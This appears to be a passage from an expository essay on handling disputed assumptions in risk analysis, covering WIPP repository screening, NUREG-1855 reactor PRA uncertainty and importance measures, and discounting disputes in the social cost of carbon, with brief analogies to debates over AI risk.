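Experts can still disagree about how to model an item once it is in the catalogue. DOE's calculations have assumed that plutonium in the repository is evenly split between two chemical states, but EPA thinks that nearly all of it will be in the more soluble one. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory's Carlsbad office, who advise DOE, have run experiments on this question. According to EPA's *WIPP News*, EPA rejects the experiments that used magnetite, an iron mineral, as inconsistent with the agreed understanding of conditions in the repository. It also rejects the earlier experiments with iron metal as poorly documented, but may accept later ones if the scientists answer its remaining questions. An entry's "what would resolve it" field could prevent some of these disputes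 by stating in advance what conditions an experiment has to meet.

DOE's next application is due by 26 November 2026, but DOE also has to ask EPA before making major changes in the meantime. In March 2024 it asked to add two panels, or groups of storage rooms, to replace lost space. EPA's *Approval of Replacement Waste Panels 11 and 12* (2025) explains that DOE's supporting calculation assumed 19 panels, the number DOE expects the finished repository to have. EPA asked for another calculation with only 12 panels, which matched the request, and approved the two panels after receiving it.

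### When a reactor assumption becomes "key"

Reactor engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often equipment failures and human errors will combine to damage a reactor's core. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) divides the uncertainty in these assessments into three types. Parameter uncertainty is about the value of an input, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty is about how to represent something, such as whether the pump keeps running in an overheated room. Completeness uncertainty is about what the model leaves out.

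This guidance, usually known as NUREG-1855, comes from the NRC. A companion report, *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), comes from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which works for the power industry. It includes a generic list of sources of model uncertainty, such as how long backup batteries last, whether debris will clog the strainers that protect emergency pumps, and how badly the seals on the main coolant pumps will leak if they lose cooling.

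A plant's owner who wants to change how the plant operates takes four steps:

1. **Identify** the sources of uncertainty, using the generic list and the plant's own assumptions.
2. **Characterise** each one by recording the assumption, the part of the model it affects and any reasonable alternatives.
3. **Test** whether a reasonable alternative would push the result past the NRC's acceptance threshold.
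4. **Report** the sources that do, and explain how the owner will deal with them.

A source is "key" only if it passes the third step. A reasonable alternative must be broadly accepted by specialists and have a technical basis at least as sound as that of the assumption it would replace.

Suppose a plant's operator wants permission to keep a backup generator out of service for longer repairs. Using the PRA, analysts calculate that this would add 0.6 core-damage accidents per million years of operation. The NRC generally regards an increase below 1 per million years as very small. The analysts test three assumptions.

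| Assumption | Reasonable alternative | Increase with the alternative | Key? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Batteries last eight hours | They last six | 0.8 per million | No |
| Pumps run without room cooling | They eventually overheat | 0.9 per million | No |
| Pump seals leak slowly | They leak quickly | 1.5 per million | Yes |

The first two assumptions may be key in combination, even though neither is key alone. If their effects multiply, using both alternatives brings the increase to 1.2 per million. Analysts therefore also have to test plausible combinations of assumptions.

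An assumption can also be key for one decision but not another. If a shorter repair period added only 0.2 accidents per million years, fast-leaking seals would raise the increase to 0.5, and the assumption about seals would no longer be key. The test resembles a decision VOI calculation, except that it doesn't account for how likely the alternative is.

The NRC can still approve a request after a key source of uncertainty is found. The owner can collect better evidence, ask for less, or promise not to work on other safety equipment while the generator is out of service. The NRC also considers safety margins and whether several independent layers of protection remain. AI has no agreed threshold of this kind, so anyone applying the test to AI would first have to name a decision and the level of risk that would change it.

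### Two measures of importance

A PRA can contain thousands of events, far too many to test by hand. Analysts use importance measures to find the ones that deserve attention. Let *R* be the accident frequency, *R*₀ the frequency if a given event never happens, and *R*₁ the frequency if it is certain to happen. Then

Fussell-Vesely importance = (*R* − *R*₀) ÷ *R*

risk achievement worth = *R*₁ ÷ *R*.

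An event's Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that involves that event. Its risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the event were certain.

Suppose a plant has an accident frequency of 20 per million years. A backup generator and a valve both contribute to it:

| | Generator fails | Valve sticks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of failure | 5% | 0.01% |
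| Accidents involving the failure, per million years | 10 | 0.2 |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 50% | 1% |
| Accidents if failure is certain, per million years | 210 | 2,020 |
| Risk achievement worth | 10.5 | 101 |

Improving the generator would reduce the risk more than improving the valve, since a generator that never failed would halve the risk and a perfect valve would hardly change it. But the plant's safety depends heavily on the valve remaining as reliable as the engineers think, because the total risk would roughly double if it failed 100 times as often as they estimated.

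These measures work best when accidents can happen by several routes. In the invented AI model *P* = *a* × *b* × *c*, every input has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100%, because setting any one of them to zero reduces the risk to zero. Risk achievement worth is 1 divided by the input's probability, which gives 1.25 for *a*, 3.3 for *b* and 5 for *c*, so it ranks the least likely premise highest even if everyone agrees about it. Neither measure uses a range of values for an input, so they can't identify a crux without separate evidence that the input is uncertain or disputed.

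### Disputed accidents in 1990

The NRC dealt with strong disagreements among experts well before NUREG-1855. Its 1990 study of severe accidents at five US nuclear plants, NUREG-1150, asked panels of specialists for probability distributions on questions that experiments and computer models had not settled. The analysts gave the experts equal weight and drew values from the combined distributions to produce a range of results. For the Surry plant in Virginia, the study estimated between 7 and 130 core-damage accidents per million years from causes inside the plant, with a median of 23 and a mean of 40.

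One question about Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, was whether molten fuel spreading across the containment floor would melt through the steel wall meant to keep radioactive material inside. Some experts thought this very likely and others very unlikely. Research in the early 1990s found that the answer depends mainly on water. The wall would almost certainly fail if the floor were dry, but would be very unlikely to fail if water covered it. The crux then became the much more practical question of whether operators could get water there in time, which an average of the experts' original probabilities would not have revealed.

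The panels also considered whether a reactor vessel that failed under high pressure could spray out enough molten fuel to overheat and burst the containment. Later experiments and analyses found this very unlikely in plants with large, strong containments, but not in some plants with weaker ones.

In 2012 the NRC published new analyses of possible accidents at Surry and Peach Bottom, which found that the accidents would generally develop more slowly and release less radioactive material than earlier studies had estimated. The main results averaged over different weather conditions but used single best estimates for other uncertain inputs. A follow-up analysis varied those inputs too. Research since 1990 had revised the ranges for these inputs, but analysts still needed to use ranges.

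### What screening can miss

Nobody can prove that a catalogue is complete. Before 2011, most PRAs modelled one reactor at a time, yet three cores melted down at Fukushima that year. Practitioners compare their lists with other countries' lists and invite outside review. They also avoid relying on the list alone. EPA requires only a "reasonable expectation" that WIPP will stay within its release limits, and the calculated releases are far enough below those limits to leave some room for omissions. NUREG-1855 lets an analyst deal with a known gap by estimating its effect pessimistically, or by requesting only changes that the gap would not affect.

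Items that are negligible individually may still matter together. Ten independent events, each just under WIPP's cut-off of 1 in 10,000, have a combined probability of almost 1 in 1,000, which is close to EPA's limit on the probability of a release above 10 units. Many of the excluded events are probably far less likely than the cut-off, but DOE mostly gives qualitative arguments for excluding them, so nobody can add up their probabilities to check.

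More seriously, a screening decision can assume the answer to the question in dispute. When DOE compiled its catalogue, it removed items about errors in construction, operation and decommissioning, reasoning that its quality-control procedures would ensure the work was done properly. In February 2014 an accidental release of radioactive material contaminated the south end of the repository. Workers could not maintain the tunnels there safely, so DOE abandoned one panel and cancelled the barriers planned for four others. The accident did not push the calculated releases over the limits, but the finished repository will differ from the design that the screening assumed. DOE could correct its calculations because it had to report the changes and apply for recertification.

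Regulations can settle disputes in advance too. EPA's rules limit the future human activities in WIPP's calculations to mining and drilling, and they treat accidental drilling for resources as the worst kind of intrusion. DOE bases the future drilling rate on the past 100 years. Someone who expects people to drill far more in 3,000 years, or to dig up the waste on purpose, cannot make that case within the screening process. EPA answers that future drillers may want different resources, but present rates still provide an estimate. This is a sensible way to decide when nobody can forecast technology that far ahead. A registry of cruxes should still mark such an item as settled by rule, so that readers don't assume the evidence settled it.

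Reactor risk assessments test an assumption only against "reasonable" alternatives, which can exclude an alternative with weaker support than the standard assumption even if it would change the decision. NUREG-1855 also lets analysts use a widely accepted "consensus model" without testing alternatives to it. This saves effort where specialists agree. In AI risk, though, the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 study each thought the other camp was making the extraordinary claim, so either could use such a rule to exclude the other's assumptions. The SSHAC procedure for earthquake studies offers some protection, because the people who argue for a model do not decide its weight.

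Catalogues also take more work as their scope grows. NRC (2012) describes a workshop with EPRI on uncertainties in assessments of fires, earthquakes, shut-down reactors, and what happens after core damage. NRC lists a further EPRI report alongside the original guidance, and its *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) has 18 modules. WIPP's list has stayed almost the same length since 1996 because DOE merges similar items and concentrates each review on new information. Even so, DOE updated 84 entries in 2019 and changed four decisions, only one of which added anything to the calculation.

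## Disputed assumptions in the social cost of carbon

When governments put a price on climate damage, they settle a disputed assumption, the discount rate, by rule. In 2022 the US government's most commonly cited figure was $51 of harm per tonne of carbon dioxide, which it calculated by discounting future harm at 3% a year. Economists disagree about that rate partly because they disagree about what people today owe to later generations, which climate measurements cannot settle.

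### From emissions to a price

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, describe the usual calculation in four steps:

1. Project population and economic output, and use them to project emissions.
2. Use a climate model to turn emissions into temperatures and sea levels.
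3. Put a money value on the resulting damage.
4. Discount the damage in each future year to its value today, and add up the years.

Researchers run the calculation twice, the second time with a small pulse of extra emissions. The difference in damage, divided by the size of the pulse, is the cost per tonne:

social cost = Σ (extra damage per tonne in a year × discount factor for that year).

The sum in Rennert and colleagues' model runs to 2300, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long. Over such periods the discount rate *r* has a huge effect. Harm that occurs *t* years from now has a present value of

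harm ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ.

A $1,000 harm a century from now is worth $249 today at a discount rate of 1.4% a year and $12 at 4.5%. If the harm is two centuries away, the figures are $62 and 15 cents.

Economists often build the discount rate from three parts:

*r* = ρ + η*g*.

Here *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. The pure rate of time preference, ρ, discounts people's welfare just because they live later. The parameter η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

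### Nordhaus runs his model with Stern's discounting

In 2006 the British government published the *Stern Review*, a study led by the economist Nicholas Stern that called for large and immediate cuts in emissions. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives Stern's preferred discount rate as 1.4%, much lower than the rates in traditional models. This rate combines a ρ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%. Stern argued that people's welfare should count equally whenever they live, and that the only reason to discount future welfare is the chance that humanity will have died out.

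The American economist William Nordhaus had recommended modest cuts that would become stricter over time. His model, DICE, started with a ρ of 3% and an η of 1, which gives a discount rate of 4.5% if growth is 1.5%. To find out why his results differed so much from Stern's, he put Stern's ρ into DICE and changed nothing else in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2006). He then ran DICE a third time with the same ρ and a higher η. He reported prices per ton of carbon, which the last column converts.

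| Calculation | ρ | η | Price per ton of carbon | Price per ton of CO₂ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DICE, standard | 3%, falling slowly | 1 | $17.12 | $4.67 |
| DICE with Stern's ρ | 0.1% | 1 | $159 | $43 |
| DICE with Stern's ρ and a higher η | 0.1% | 2.25 | $19.55 | $5.33 |
| *Stern Review* | 0.1% | 1 | $311 | $85 |

Changing ρ alone multiplied the price by more than nine. On a log scale, that accounts for 77% of the gap between the standard DICE price and Stern's. Nordhaus could not identify the source of the remaining factor of two, because the *Stern Review* used a different model. The 77% might also have been different if he had changed the other assumptions first, since he found that results are extremely sensitive to other inputs when ρ is near zero. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that the two men disagreed mainly about discounting and much less about the climate.

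In the third run, however, Nordhaus accepted Stern's near-zero ρ but required the model to match the returns that investors earn. If capital earns 5% a year and consumption grows by 2%, a model can match both with a ρ of 3% and an η of 1, or with a ρ of zero and an η of 2.5. In DICE, a ρ of 0.1% required an η of 2.25, and the carbon price fell almost to its original level. Someone can therefore agree with Stern that later generations count equally and still get close to Nordhaus's price. The crux between them is whether market returns should constrain the ethical inputs.

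### Facts and values in one number

A crux is factual if evidence about the world could settle it, and a crux of values if two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about it. The discount rate involves both kinds. Future growth and the chance of extinction are factual matters. For example, Stern's assumed extinction risk of 0.1% a year implies a 9.5% chance that humanity dies out within a century, which someone could dispute on factual grounds alone. How much to care about later or richer people is a question of values.

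Arguments can change people's minds about a crux of values by showing what a position implies, even though evidence can't settle it. Nordhaus pointed out that the *Stern Review* projected consumption per person to rise from $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200, or to $81,000 with severe climate damage. Under the policy, people today would therefore make sacrifices for people about ten times richer. He also calculated that applying Stern's discounting to the whole economy would nearly double the world's savings rate and cut current consumption by about 14%.

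Nordhaus's own alternative, an η of 2.25, has awkward implications too. It implies that a dollar is worth 178 times as much to someone with a tenth of the income. This gives less weight to harm to rich future people, but applying it consistently also means giving far more weight to harm in poor countries today. Nordhaus's third run doesn't include that effect because DICE treats the world as one average consumer.

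Dietz and Stern (2014) kept a high ρ in DICE, although they considered it ethically problematic, and changed the model's factual assumptions. They allowed climate change to affect the sources of economic growth, made damage rise more steeply with temperature, and gave more weight to the risk of severe warming. DICE then recommended strong controls on emissions. Someone who rejects Stern's ethics could therefore still support a similar policy if they accept these factual claims. Running a model with one side's values and the other side's factual assumptions is an easy way to find out which kind of crux matters, and two people who disagree about AI risk could do the same.

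Economists are also unsure which market rate to use. In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) agreed that Stern's conclusions came mainly from a very low discount rate, but argued that economists are much less sure which interest rate to use for climate change. Rennert and colleagues based their preferred rate on interest rates, as Nordhaus would want, and arrived at 2%, much closer to Stern's 1.4% than to 4.5%. Their rate is lower partly because interest rates have fallen substantially over recent decades, and partly because they used the return on safe investments, while Nordhaus used the higher return on capital in general.

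### Coding a literature by its assumptions

Nordhaus compared two models. Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, compared a whole literature. They searched 2,839 abstracts and found 147 studies from 2000 to 2020 with original estimates of the global social cost of carbon. The studies contained 1,823 estimates, some of them full distributions. For each one the researchers recorded 31 features, including the discount rate, the emissions scenario and which inputs the study had varied. They also recorded whether the model had any of nine structural changes compared with a simple model like DICE:

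- **Climate:** a better representation of the Earth system, or tipping points in the climate
- **Damage:** tipping points in damage, harm to economic growth, or limits on how far other goods can replace nature
- **Preferences:** extra weight for harm to poor people, or separate treatment of risk and time
- **Uncertainty:** learning more as time passes, or doubt about which model is right

Harm to growth matters because it accumulates. If warming lowers each year's output by 1%, output in a century is 1% lower than it would have been. If warming instead reduces growth from 2% to 1.9% a year, output in a century is 9% lower. The idea that nature is hard to replace goes back at least to *An even sterner review* (Sterner and Persson, 2008), which used DICE to test what happens if nature becomes more valuable relative to other goods as it gets scarcer.

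Moore and colleagues summarised the literature by giving each study the same weight, however many estimates it contained. For emissions around 2020, the mean was $132 per tonne and the median was $39. A few very high estimates account for the difference, and these come disproportionately from studies that include harm to economic growth.

### Which assumptions explain the variation

Moore and colleagues then divided the variance in the logarithm of the estimates among the assumptions. The table below gives each assumption's share of the variance that their statistical model could explain. The last column is a rough classification that does not come from their study.

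| Assumption | Share | Mainly about |
|---|---:|---|
| Discounting | 25% | Values, with some facts |
| Which model, and doubt about models | 24% | Both |
| Harm to economic growth | 13% | Facts |
| Earth system | 7% | Facts |
| Inputs to the damage calculation | 6% | Facts, with some values |
| How far other goods can replace nature | 5% | Both |
| η | 4% | Values |
| Extra weight for harm to poor people | 3% | Values |
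| Everything else | 12% | Mostly facts |

Discounting accounts for the largest share of the variation, but discounting, η and the inputs to the damage calculation together explain only 35%. Most of the rest comes from structural choices, which an analyst who varied only the numerical inputs of one model would miss.

These shares differ from Sobol indices because an analyst who calculates Sobol indices chooses the range of each input, while Moore and colleagues had to use whatever researchers had published. An assumption that few studies vary gets a small share even if it has a large effect. For example, an assumption that doubles the social cost adds only about a thirteenth as much variance if 2% of estimates include it as it would if half of them did. This probably explains why extra weight on harm to poor people has a share of only 3%, even though it more than doubles an estimate on average,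 the largest effect of any structural change. Climate tipping points, which appear in only about 2% of the literature, have a share of 0%. The table is therefore a poor guide to what researchers should study next, although it explains well why published estimates differ.

Discounting plays a much larger role in Rennert and colleagues' breakdown of why their mean of $185 is so much higher than the $44 from a 2016 version of DICE. New climate and economic projections, along with a new discounting method, added $15. New damage calculations added $21, and reducing the discount rate from 3% to 2% added $105, or 74% of the increase. Their breakdown explains the gap between two estimates rather than the variance across many, so it doesn't contradict Moore and colleagues' 25%.

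The order of the changes also matters, as results elsewhere in Rennert and colleagues' article make clear:

| | 3% discount rate | 2% discount rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| DICE's damage calculation | $59 | $152 |
| New damage calculation | $80 | $185 |

Changing the discount rate before the damage calculation, rather than after it, reduces the amount it adds from $105 to $93 and its share of the total increase from 74% to 66%. The damage calculation's share rises from 15% to 23%, but the discount rate still contributes the most.

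Rennert and colleagues also kept most factual uncertainty separate from the choice of discounting. Their 10,000 simulations varied emissions, growth, population, the climate and two kinds of damage, but used fixed values of ρ and η. At a 2% discount rate, 90% of the results lie between $44 and $413, a ninefold range. Lowering the rate from 3% to 1.5% raises the mean from $80 to $308, about a fourfold difference. Much factual uncertainty would therefore remain even if people agreed about discounting. Much of it concerns farming, where the 90% range runs from a benefit of $23 to a cost of $263.

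The damage calculation still contains some value judgements. Deaths from heat and cold account for $90 of the $185. Rennert and colleagues valued a death in proportion to a country's income, so a death in a country with a tenth of US income per person counts a tenth as much as a US death. Someone who values all lives equally would get a different total from the same forecast of deaths.

### Adjusting for what the literature leaves out

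Published estimates of the social cost of carbon reflect which models are easy to use and which questions interest researchers. Moore and colleagues therefore surveyed researchers who had published such estimates in 2022. Of the 176 they invited, 68 replied and 48 gave complete answers. The survey asked for the average estimate in the literature, the respondent's own best estimate, and the reasons for any difference. On average, respondents put the literature's estimate at $60 and their own at $142. They attributed the largest parts of the $82 gap to the damage calculation ($16), the difficulty of replacing nature ($13) and the pure rate of time preference, ρ ($9).

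The survey also asked respondents how far they agreed that including each structural change produces better estimates. Moore and colleagues converted the answers into probabilities of including each change, which averaged between 58% and 69%. In the literature, between 2% and 23% of estimates included each change. For discount rates, they used an earlier survey of economists, in which the mean rate was 2.3%, compared with 3.4% in the literature.

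They combined all this using a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits the estimates in two, using one assumption at a time, such as the discount rate, until it reaches small groups of similar estimates. The researchers drew about 1,800 combinations of assumptions in line with the experts' views and collected the published estimates that best matched each one. The resulting distribution has a mean of $283, a median of $185 and a 90% range of $32 to $874. In the same model, adding all nine structural changes to a simple DICE-like structure raises the mean from $186 to $367.

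One objection is that the estimates are not independent, because many studies share authors or build on the same few models. Moore and colleagues tried sampling methods that accounted for shared authors and each study's citation count, and the distribution of published estimates hardly changed. This addresses the concern about shared authors better than the one about shared models, because two teams with no members in common can still rely on the same old damage calculation.

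Missing combinations of assumptions are a more serious problem. Few or no studies include several of the structural changes at once, and a random forest can only average the estimates that exist. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot predict how untested combinations would interact. They also tried a regression that multiplies the separate effects by adding them on a log scale. Its mean was $633, more than twice the random forest's $283. They prefer the random forest because the regression is worse at capturing interactions and uncertainty about inputs, but the gap shows how much the estimate depends on combinations that hardly anyone has modelled.

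The experts' best estimate of $142 is also only half of $283. Moore and colleagues suggest that the experts misjudged the average in the literature but were right that corrections would roughly double it. That is possible, but if the experts were better at judging the cost than the size of the correction, their answers support a figure close to the $132 already in the literature. The experts had also written the studies, so some were rating improvements they had introduced.

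The experts' answers are hardest to interpret where ethics is involved. A respondent might oppose giving extra weight to harm to poor people on moral grounds, or might accept the principle but think that existing studies apply it badly. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their survey can't distinguish these reasons. Agreement among experts about tipping points is some evidence about the climate, but agreement about how much weight to give poor or future people mainly reflects economists' values, which a government has no obligation to share. The $283 figure averages over both empirical and ethical disagreement, which makes sense for someone who is unsure about the ethics and trusts the economists' judgement.

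A government that has settled on a pure rate of time preference (ρ) needs the estimate for that rate. Germany's environment agency publishes two figures, which Moore and colleagues convert to $223 for a ρ of 1% and $777 for a ρ of zero. The agency uses the first as its main benchmark and the second to test how much the choice of ρ matters.
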